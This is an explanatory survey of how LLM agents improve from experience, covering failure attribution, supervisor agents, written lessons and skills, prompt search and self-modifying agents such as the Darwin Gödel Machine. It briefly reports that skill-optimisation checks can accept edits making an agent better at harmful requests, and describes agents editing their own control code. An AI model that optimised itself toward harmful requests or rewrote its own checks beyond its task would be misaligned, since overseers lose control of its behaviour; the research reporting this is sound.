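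GPT-4o then tried to match the labels. When it read a whole log at once, it named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average. It found the right step more often when it went through the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the short logs, it found the step less often by reading everything at once than it would have by guessing at random. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and on the longest it was close to zero. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better.

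When an agent works alone, diagnosing a failure only requires finding the step that caused it. Even in a team, identifying the responsible agent isn't enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times, so a model can blame the right agent for the wrong action.

Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) introduced a search that follows how steps depend on one another. It found the exact step in 46.0% of failures by algorithm-built teams and 29.1% of failures by hand-designed ones. A year earlier, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, o1 had found the exact step in 13.8% of the hand-designed system's logs when it read them one step at a time. When the search missed, it usually picked a nearby step, which is often good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps. Using a larger model without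 the search did not reliably help.

Part of the remaining error may lie in the labels. For Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. Each label therefore rests on an actual change from success to failure, not on someone's opinion of the cause. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that even in this benchmark, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

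Diagnosis is more reliable across many failures than on a single one. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system caused the most failures, despite making many errors on individual logs. This helps a developer decide which part to redesign. An agent that writes a lesson after a single failure can't average out errors this way. It also needs to know more than which step went wrong. If it opened the wrong report, the right lesson could be to check dates or to ask the manager which year was meant.

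### Meeting each task only once

In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that attempt each task in a series only once and carry over whatever they can to later tasks. The agents used Agentic Context Engineering, in which a model turns experience into a written playbook that the agent reads before later tasks.

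Hu first asked whether the component that writes the playbook could improve with experience, and tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of similar tasks that reuse the same interfaces. Hu built two versions of the component with a lasting memory of its own, one of which had practised beforehand on tasks it could retry. Neither reliably beat the ordinary method. In an experiment with a smaller model, the component with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and the results got worse, possibly because nothing pruned the playbook.

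Hu also tested the playbook on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks. The playbook brought no consistent improvement over agents that did not learn. The experiment could not show why, so Hu built an automated procedure that used the trajectories and the benchmark's internal files to examine 74 tasks that agents often failed.

All 74 tasks had problems in the benchmark itself. In 35 of them, the evidence also pointed to a fault in the agent. The audit found no agent fault in the other 39, so an agent that searched its trajectory for its own mistake may have had none to find. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures do not describe Toolathlon as a whole. In benchmarks such as Who&When, every log contains a mistake by some agent, so they do not test whether agents can recognize that no agent was at fault. An agent at work must consider that it may have done nothing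 wrong, but an agent that diagnoses badly would also tend to blame the test for its own mistakes.

### Correcting an agent while it works

Mistakes can be hard to diagnose afterwards, and a retry may be impossible, so it makes sense to look for them while the agent can still fix them. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with two copies of the same frozen model. One copy, the worker, does the task. The other, the supervisor, has a separate context so that the worker's long program outputs and dead ends don't clutter it.

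The worker can report progress, or ask a question and wait for the reply. The software alerts the supervisor to errors and long silences. The supervisor can then read the relevant part of the trajectory and send guidance, which the worker receives at its next turn. The supervisor can also stop the worker.

In one task, the worker had to split a calculation across several processors and add up their results. It had every processor add the same constant, so the total included it several times. The supervisor told the worker to add the constant once, after summing the results, and the final program passed all 13 tests. In another task, the worker had spent over twenty minutes tuning a program for a programming game without winning enough matches. The supervisor told it to start from a published program instead, which worked.

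Xiao and colleagues compared PILOT with several ordinary coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. With the model GLM-5.1, PILOT passed 71.9%, against 65.7% for Pi, the agent it extends. With Kimi-K2.6, the figures were 71.3% and 66.9%. On two software-repair benchmarks, PILOT led with both models on one and only with GLM-5.1 on the other.

Steering explains only part of this. Xiao and colleagues read the successful trajectories and counted those in which the supervisor found a real problem, the worker followed its advice and the task succeeded because of it. With Kimi-K2.6, these made up 10.6% of successes, and nearly 20% on hard tasks. With GLM-5.1 they made up only 2.3%, or less than two points of PILOT's six-point lead over Pi. The rest may come from how PILOT divides the work, or from chance, since each figure is an average of only two runs. A supervisor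 with the same weights as the worker may also miss mistakes that the worker finds plausible.

PILOT can also save skills and notes for later runs. To test this, Xiao and colleagues ran all 89 tasks repeatedly, keeping those written during successful runs and discarding those written during failed ones. The best pass rate over 20 further rounds was 80.9% with each model, a gain of 14.6 points for GLM-5.1 and 12.4 for Kimi-K2.6. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they compare the best of many noisy rounds with a single starting round, in which both models did worse than in the earlier tests. Measured from those tests, the gains are about 9 and 10 points.

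The runs also became shorter. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and developers usually pay by the token. Between the first few rounds and the last few, average output per task fell from 28,500 tokens to 16,300 with GLM-5.1, and from 41,900 to 22,100 with Kimi-K2.6. These counts include the supervisor's output but not the text that the two copies read, which may have increased as the library of skills grew. Every round used the same 89 tasks, so a skill could save tokens just by recording how to solve one of them.

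## Written lessons, playbooks and skills

An agent with frozen weights can save effort on a repeated task by writing down the solution. To do better on other tasks, it has to write lessons that still apply when the details change. The same model will later read these notes with an otherwise empty context, so anything they leave out is lost.

### What an agent can write down

Suppose a user asks an agent how much money they have sent to their roommates since January. The agent searches the user's payment app for descriptions with words such as "rent" and "utilities", and answers 79. The right total is 1,068, because most of the payments had other descriptions. The agent should have looked in the phone's contacts, which show who the roommates are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, use this case to show a model how to draw a lesson from a mistake. An agent could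 keep the experience in several forms:

- A raw trajectory would include the search for "rent" and the wrong total.
- A lesson is a short rule, such as "find roommates in the phone's contacts, not from payment descriptions".
- A playbook is an organised, growing set of lessons, which might hold this one beside others about music and email.
- A skill is a procedure that the agent can call on again, such as a script that looks up the roommates and adds up the payments to them.

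A trajectory records everything, but it can run to thousands of words, and the agent has to work out again which step mattered. A lesson is quick to read, but its value depends on whether the diagnosis behind it was right. A script saves the most work, but it can stop working when the payment app changes its interface.

### Storing, finding and pruning notes

Storage is the easy part, since text files or a small database will do. It is harder to get the right notes into the context. The software can load everything at the start of each task, which costs more as the notes accumulate. It can list only names and one-line descriptions and leave the agent to open what looks useful, as coding agents usually do with skills. Or it can search by meaning. For that, a model turns each stored task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar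 numbers. The software then picks the notes whose embedding *v* is closest to the embedding *u* of the new task, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This kind of search can go wrong when two tasks sound alike but need different methods, such as cancelling an order and finding out why one was cancelled.

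Notes also pile up, and some are redundant, contradictory or wrong from the start. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early designs that handle this differently. ExpeL does all its learning before use. It practises on training tasks, and a model extracts general insights from the successes and failures into a collection that then stays fixed. For each new task, the agent receives these insights and the most similar successful trajectories. Dynamic Cheatsheet learns during use. After each task, a model revises one compact memory of rules of thumb and code fragments, keeping what seems useful and changing or dropping the rest.

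### Learning from successes and failures

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory for agents that meet a stream of tasks and never see the right answers. It works as follows:

1. Retrieve: the software finds the most similar earlier task by its embedding and puts the lessons from it into the agent's instructions. It also tells the agent to discuss, at each step, whether it wants to use each lesson.
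2. Attempt: the agent does the task.
3. Judge: the same model reads the request, the trajectory and the final state of the web page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. Extract: the model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it. Its instructions ask for lessons that apply beyond one website or request.
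5. Store: the software adds the new lessons and removes nothing.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. In one test, a user asked for the date of their first purchase from an online shop. Without stored lessons, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With them, it retrieved a hint to open the full order history and found the right date.

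Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank mainly on WebArena, using 684 of the benchmark's tasks on shopping, administration, forum and coding websites. They compared it with Synapse, which stores raw trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores routines taken from successful runs.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
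| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

All three memories used the same search and the same way of adding notes, so the differences come from what each one stored. The agents also needed fewer steps, with most of the reduction on tasks they completed. Judging the runs and writing lessons used extra tokens, but shorter runs offset about two fifths of these, and the total rose by about 4%. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. OpenAI later found that the benchmark's tests were often faulty. Both models are from 2025, so the size of the gains may not hold for current ones.

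Learning from failures helped, though less than learning from successes. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a further gain of about six tasks. Adding failures to AWM, which copies routines from past runs, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a routine copied from a failed run repeats the failure, while a written lesson can warn against it.

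More attempts at each task led to better lessons. When the agent made five attempts and the model compared them before writing any lessons, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 48.8% to 51.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But giving the agent more lessons to read lowered its success rate. On the shopping tasks, the rate was 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task and 44.4% with lessons from four.

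The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, so it labeled many failures as successes and vice versa. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that results hardly changed between 70% and 90%, though they were best with a perfect judge. A lesson may still be useful when the verdict is wrong, because advice such as "use the site's filters" can be sound even if the run it came from failed. The agent may also depend little on the content of its lessons.

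### Editing a playbook in small pieces

A model that rewrites its whole memory after every task can lose most of it in a single rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse, and observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as payments, music and email. After 60 tasks, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. Less drastic rewrites can also drop details gradually, until only generic advice remains.

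Their method, Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the playbook. It divides the work among three roles, which the same model can fill:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and the feedback, such as error messages or test results. It identifies the mistake, its cause and the right approach, and it marks the entries that the generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral.
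3. The curator compares the reflection with the playbook and writes only what is missing.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, adds the new entries and updates the counts on the old ones.
5. From time to time, the software compares entries by their embeddings and merges those that say nearly the same thing. It can also prune old or little-used entries when the playbook grows too long.

The mistake about the roommates leads to an entry roughly like this one, with the wording shortened:

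```
ctx-00263    helpful: 1    harmful: 0
Always resolve identities from the correct source app.
To find roommates or other contacts, search the Phone app.
Don't guess from payment descriptions or name patterns.
```

The identifier lets the software change this entry without touching the others. The counts show whether the entry has been useful since. A person who finds a wrong or outdated entry can delete it.

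With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 59.4% after practice on separate training tasks. In that run, the reflector had access to the correct solutions to the training tasks. When it had only the results of running the agent's code, the score still reached 57.2%. An agent that practised this way and then kept updating its playbook during the test scored 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

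Most of the gain depended on the small edits. On the easier half of the benchmark, the average score was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3% when it made small edits. This comparison is the most direct evidence that how an agent updates its notes can matter as much as what it learns from each task. But it comes from one model on one benchmark, and Hu found no consistent benefit from the same method on Toolathlon's more varied tasks.

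AppWorld also gives good feedback, because code that calls an app wrongly usually produces an error. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on a task with no such signal, labeling items in financial reports with one of 139 categories. With the correct labels to learn from, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3%. Without them, accuracy was 71.1% after practice and 67.3% when the agent updated its playbook during the test. The reflector still wrote lessons, but it had little information about which answers were wrong.

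A long playbook also makes every task more expensive, because the agent has to read it. On AppWorld, the input per task rose from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this reduced the bill for input by 83%. The saving depends on the playbook staying mostly the same from one task to the next, so it helps to keep edits small.

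### Skills that have to pass a test

A skill, unlike a lesson, sets out a whole procedure. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, is the best-known early example. It wrote short programs for tasks such as fighting a zombie, saved the ones that a model judged successful, and reused them in longer programs. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) traces ReasoningBank and current methods for improving skills back to Voyager and ExpeL.

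Today a skill is usually a folder. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format as a file of written instructions named SKILL.md, plus optional scripts, templates or reference documents. Most skills are just text. Of about 767,000 skill folders that Li and colleagues could download, 60% held a single file.

An agent that saves every procedure it writes will save bad ones, so many systems test a skill before keeping it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes several of these tests. One system keeps a program only if it works when run on test trajectories. Another removes functions from its collection based on how well their results agree. According to the survey, passing a generated test may show only that a function doesn't crash. For example, a script could add up payments made to the wrong people and still run without errors.

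A stricter approach is to measure whether the agent does better with the skill. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) writes the goal as finding the skill *s* with the highest average score:

$$J(s) = \frac{r_1(s) + r_2(s) + \dots + r_n(s)}{n}$$

Each *r* is the agent's score, with the skill, on one of *n* tasks of the same kind. The model and the rest of the scaffold stay fixed. The tasks are split into training tasks, which the agent learns from; validation tasks, which are used to choose which version of the skill to keep; and test tasks, which measure the final result.

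*SkillOpt* (2026) applies this to a single skill document. One model attempts a batch of training tasks with the current document. A second model, the optimiser, reads the scored attempts and proposes a limited number of edits. The software then tests the edited document on the validation tasks and keeps a list of rejected edits. In the released version, which *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes, the optimiser may make at most four edits at a time, and the new document replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher. The limit works like a small step size in ordinary training, because it prevents one misleading batch from changing the whole document.

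The final documents in *SkillOpt* contained only one to four accepted edits and were less than 2,000 tokens long. This suggests that most of the edits a model proposes after reading its attempts do not measurably help.

A validation score is still a noisy measure. Suppose an agent passes each validation task half the time, and a bad edit lowers its true pass rate to 45%. If the software runs both versions once on 20 validation tasks, the worse version will score higher about a third of the time. With 200 tasks, this happens about 15% of the time. Some accepted edits may therefore be lucky, so the final measurement needs separate test tasks. The check can also accept a harmful edit if it raises the score. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, one set of tasks gave higher scores for carrying out harmful requests, so an edit that made the agent better at them could pass.

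### How much skills help, and who should write them

Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills and built SkillsBench to find out whether skills work. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and laboratory science. Most of the tasks would take a person at least an hour. Automatic tests determine whether the agent passes. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task three times with skills that people had selected for that task, and three times without.

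Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain varied by scaffold even with the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent. Natural science tasks gained the most, at 28.8 points. Software engineering gained only 11.6 and mathematics 9.7, presumably because models have seen more about these fields in training.

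These averages are higher than an ordinary user should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they required each accepted task to be much easier with skills. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 on their scale of 0 to 12, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence comes from agents that are given the right skill and have no memory of earlier work, and describes a test in which the agent must choose from an installed library. Scores from different versions of SkillsBench are not comparable. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), version 1.1 shares 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks changed.

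Even selected skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a more complicated procedure than the task needed, replaced a better approach the model would have used anyway, or directed the agent to a program it could not debug. Including guidance in each skill on when not to use it might prevent much of this.

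Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' argument that models do best with long, detailed playbooks and can pick out what matters for themselves. Their results only partly support that argument, because on the financial labelling task a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens did as well as one limited to 100,000. The best skills in SkillsBench were also detailed. They gave working scripts, the right data source or the exact file format, and left out general explanation. Agents probably need specific information, and a document's length is a poor guide to how much of it the document contains.

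Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The results were worse than with no skills at all:

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
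| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some of the skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. In other runs, the second agent never found the skills, or writing them interfered with solving the task. The low scores therefore came from faults in the procedure as well as bad advice.

The experiment shows that writing skills down is not enough by itself, but it does not test whether agents can write useful skills by learning from outcomes. The agent that wrote the skills had not attempted the task, so it could only write down what the model already knew. The second agent had the same weights, so it already knew this too. Skills that people wrote added knowledge from outside the model, while ReasoningBank, ACE and *SkillOpt* add information about what happened when the agent tried the task.

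### Whether agents use what they store

An agent may do better with a memory for reasons unrelated to the memory's content. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the stored experience and checking whether the agent's results changed too. If an agent relies on a lesson, replacing the lesson with nonsense should make its results worse.

They tested four systems: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which a team of agents shares one memory. Between them, the experiments covered 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine environments, which included question answering, mathematics, household tasks and websites. Some of the systems store both raw trajectories and lessons, so Zhao and colleagues changed each separately:

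| Change | To raw trajectories | To lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | The heading stays but the text goes | The same |
| Shuffled | The steps appear in random order | Not used |
| Corrupted | Not used | Error codes replace some of the words |
| Replaced | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | Generic remarks, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Filled | Not used | Rows of meaningless symbols |

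In a further condition, they removed the whole section, including its heading.

Agents depended heavily on raw trajectories. This was clearest on the text-based household tasks that Shinn and colleagues had used to test Reflexion. With the open model Qwen3-235B, G-Memory scored 78.4%. Replacing the human-selected examples with trajectories from unrelated tasks lowered the score to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own recorded trajectories lowered the score from 75.4% to 47.0%.

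Changing the lessons usually made little difference. In the same household tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 77.6% when rows of symbols replaced every lesson. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL on 100 questions that required facts from several articles, scored 53% with the real lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones, differences small enough that they could be chance. Zhao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion weights. The larger models scored higher overall, but changing the lessons had as little effect on them as on the smaller ones, even though each model had written its own lessons.

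To check whether the raw trajectories had kept the agent from using the lessons, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. On all four groups of WebArena tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when they removed the lessons. But it did about as well with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless lessons as with the real ones, and occasionally slightly better. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive to the changes.

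The lessons helped, but apparently not because of their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simply having a block of text there, or the style of that text, may have an effect. A more specific explanation is the instructions around the lessons. ReasoningBank tells the agent to discuss whether each lesson applies before every action. This may make the agent think more carefully about what to do next, even if the lesson is a row of symbols. If so, some of the gain that Ouyang and colleagues measured comes from the instruction, and it is less surprising that a judge with 70% accuracy did almost as well as one with 90%.

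The general pattern had exceptions. On difficult science and engineering questions, changes to trajectories and changes to lessons affected agents about equally. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, neither kind of change had much effect. On one of these sets, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its experience intact and between 63% and 65% after each change.

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. One is that many lessons are too vague or do not fit the task. They examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In some, the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In others, the agent relied on an assumption that did not match the page, or drew a conclusion without checking it. In one case, a user asked for the names and prices of chargers made by Anker. The agent typed the name into the search box but never submitted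 the search. It then saw unrelated products, followed a lesson about incomplete search results, and told the user that there were no such chargers. Without the lessons, the agent submitted the search and found the chargers.

Distraction was the most common problem for the two Qwen3 models, accounting for 61–87% of these failures depending on the website. The counts depend on verdicts that are not always reliable. In one published case, a user asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent without lessons is marked successful for answering $365.42, but another case in the same paper dates that order to May 2023.

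The proposed second cause lies in how models process their context. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the context influenced the output of Qwen3 models. For each token, they computed how fast the model's prediction error *L* would change if the token's internal representation *e* changed slightly, and then averaged over the *n* tokens in a part of the context:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

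Lessons had little influence in any layer of the model. Raw trajectories had a moderate and steady influence, and the current attempt had by far the most influence in the later layers. This fits the other results and describes the neglect of lessons in more detail, but it doesn't explain why the model neglects them.

The last cause is that some tasks do not need experience. A model that already knows the relevant facts gains little from notes about how it answered other questions. This would explain why changing the stored experience had so little effect on the questions that combine several facts.

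The experiments are only limited evidence that agents ignore their lessons. The error codes replaced just a few words in each sentence of the corrupted lessons, so an agent could still have followed them and done well. The irrelevant and meaningless lessons are better tests. Zhao and colleagues also measured success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent changes how it works.

Other evidence shows that content can matter a good deal. In the financial labelling task, Zhang and colleagues had the reflector produce harmful advice. When it did so after every training example, accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 78.3% with normal reflections and 70.7% with no playbook. An agent that ignored its playbook would not have got worse. Harmful advice after every fifth example lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the method tolerates a fair number of bad entries.

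The kind of lesson may explain the difference. One of the ExpeL lessons that Zhao and colleagues print is to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated results. A capable model would do this anyway, so replacing the lesson with symbols removes nothing it needs. The entry about roommates identifies the app that holds the right information, which the agent could not have known before trying. Zhao and colleagues did not test ACE, so it is still unknown whether agents rely more on such entries. They recommend making lessons more specific to the task and retrieving them only when the agent needs them, instead of placing them at the start of every context.

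## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

A stored lesson helps only if the agent reads it and acts on it. Suppose a coding agent keeps finishing its work without running the project's tests. It could save the note "run the tests before you finish" and then ignore it. It could instead edit its own control code to run the tests every time and send any failures back to the model. Testing would then no longer depend on the model following a note. But such an edit affects every later task, and a bad one can stop the agent from working at all.

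Helpful edits are hard to predict, so the usual method is to search for them. The software proposes a variant of the agent, runs it on a benchmark, keeps or discards it, and repeats. *SkillOpt* does this for a single document, and the same method can cover all of an agent's instructions or its whole program. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search a vast space of low-level code or raw weights. A language model narrows the search by proposing edits that make sense to a programmer.

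The researchers who set up the search, not the agent, choose the underlying model, the benchmark, the scoring program and the budget. In most systems they also write the rule for choosing which variant to build on next.

### Searching for better instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, search over prompts, the instructions that a developer writes for a model. One system may have several, such as a prompt for writing a search query and another for summarising the results. GEPA starts from simple prompts and repeats these steps:

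1. The software picks a candidate, meaning one complete set of prompts, from a pool.
2. The system attempts a small batch of training tasks with it. The software records the trajectories, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A model reads these records, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The system attempts the same batch with the new prompt. If the score is no higher, the software discards the change.
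5. A candidate that passes joins the pool, and the software scores it on each of a separate set of validation tasks.

In one experiment, the system answered questions that needed facts from several documents. The original prompt for its second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt included an explanation that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and an instruction to look for the missing document instead of paraphrasing the question. Its example was a summary about a small parish when the question is about the wider region.

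The choice in step 1 strongly affects the results. Suppose candidate A solves 14 of 20 validation tasks and candidate B solves 9, but only B solves task 7. A search that always built on the best candidate would abandon B and lose whatever it does right on task 7. GEPA keeps candidates that have the top score on at least one task and drops those that another candidate outdoes overall. It then picks at random from the remaining candidates, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Over four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always building on the top scorer added 6.1 points, and keeping the top four candidates added 5.1.

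Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make highly scored answers more likely. Both started from the small open model Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against sources (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
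| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them for validation. GEPA probably needed fewer because a model that reads the trajectory can see what went wrong, whereas GRPO reduces each attempt to a score. GRPO's lead on competition mathematics may be because better instructions can't do much for a model that needs to reason better. The comparison covers only one small model, which GRPO barely improved on some benchmarks, so it does not show that editing prompts generally beats training.

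GEPA also helps less when the agent starts from a better design. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to two established coding agents running GPT-5.4, on simulated banking tasks and command-line tasks. Average pass rates changed by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points.

### Searching for better code

A search over code can also change the agent's tools and the order in which it works. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats this cycle:

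1. The software chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, along with the benchmark's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement to the parent's design.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench attempt a further 140.
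5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing a parent favours high scores and agents with few children. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.50. After four children its weight is 0.10, slightly less than the 0.12 of a childless agent that solves 30%. The search therefore moves on from a leader whose line it has already explored. This also lets it recover from bad edits. The ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

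After 80 rounds, the score on part of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the leading open agent among those whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The search had produced tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a given piece of text, as well as a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. The absolute scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

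Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search barely improved on the starting agent, presumably because one bad edit damaged everything after it. When the original agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when agents edited themselves, so most of the improvement did not require the agent to get better at editing itself. The 11-point difference suggests that better editing also helped, but each version was run only once on SWE-bench.

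The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version with a fixed editor and the one without an archive each cost about $10,000. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

### Evidence in place of proof

The Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* can rewrite its own code only after it proves that the change would help. The proof must also account for the time the machine would lose by searching further for a better rewrite. This requirement would prevent harmful rewrites as long as the machine's assumptions about its environment were true, but it would also block helpful rewrites that the machine could not prove helpful.

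Zhang and colleagues use the example of a new testing tool to explain why it is impossible in practice to prove beforehand that a change will help an agent. A tool that sounds useful may confuse an agent whose model learned to work with a different one. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tries the tool and measures the result. This is practical because coding tests are repeatable, so a bad variant costs some money but does no lasting damage. However, the result depends partly on luck.

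### When the best score is luck

Suppose a search produces 20 variants that are all equally good. Each has a true pass rate of 50%, and the software tests each on 50 tasks with independent outcomes. The measured score of a variant then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so

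$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx 0.50 + 1.87 \times 0.071 \approx 0.63$$

The winner appears about 13 points better than it is. If the starting agent's true rate was also 50%, the search would seem to have produced a large gain when it had improved nothing.

A longer search increases this error. With 80 equal variants, the winner's score would be about 17 points too high. A larger test reduces the error, to about 7 points with 200 tasks and 20 variants. Repeating the search would not reveal the problem, because each new winner would again score about 63%.

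The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks that were not used to choose it. In the example, its expected score on these is 50%, and with 500 fresh tasks its measured score would usually fall within 2 or 3 points of that. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks would also remove the luck of the first run, but it would not reveal edits that help only on those tasks. The fresh tasks lose their value if developers use them to choose among several finalists, because that is another round of selection.

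Real searches usually exaggerate less than this, because every variant passes some tasks and fails others, which leaves less room for luck, and because some variants really are better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot result, the winner gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where it went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so even the smaller gain is slightly inflated. Some of the difference between the two gains may also come from edits that suited the 50 tasks, and the two scores alone can't separate this from luck.

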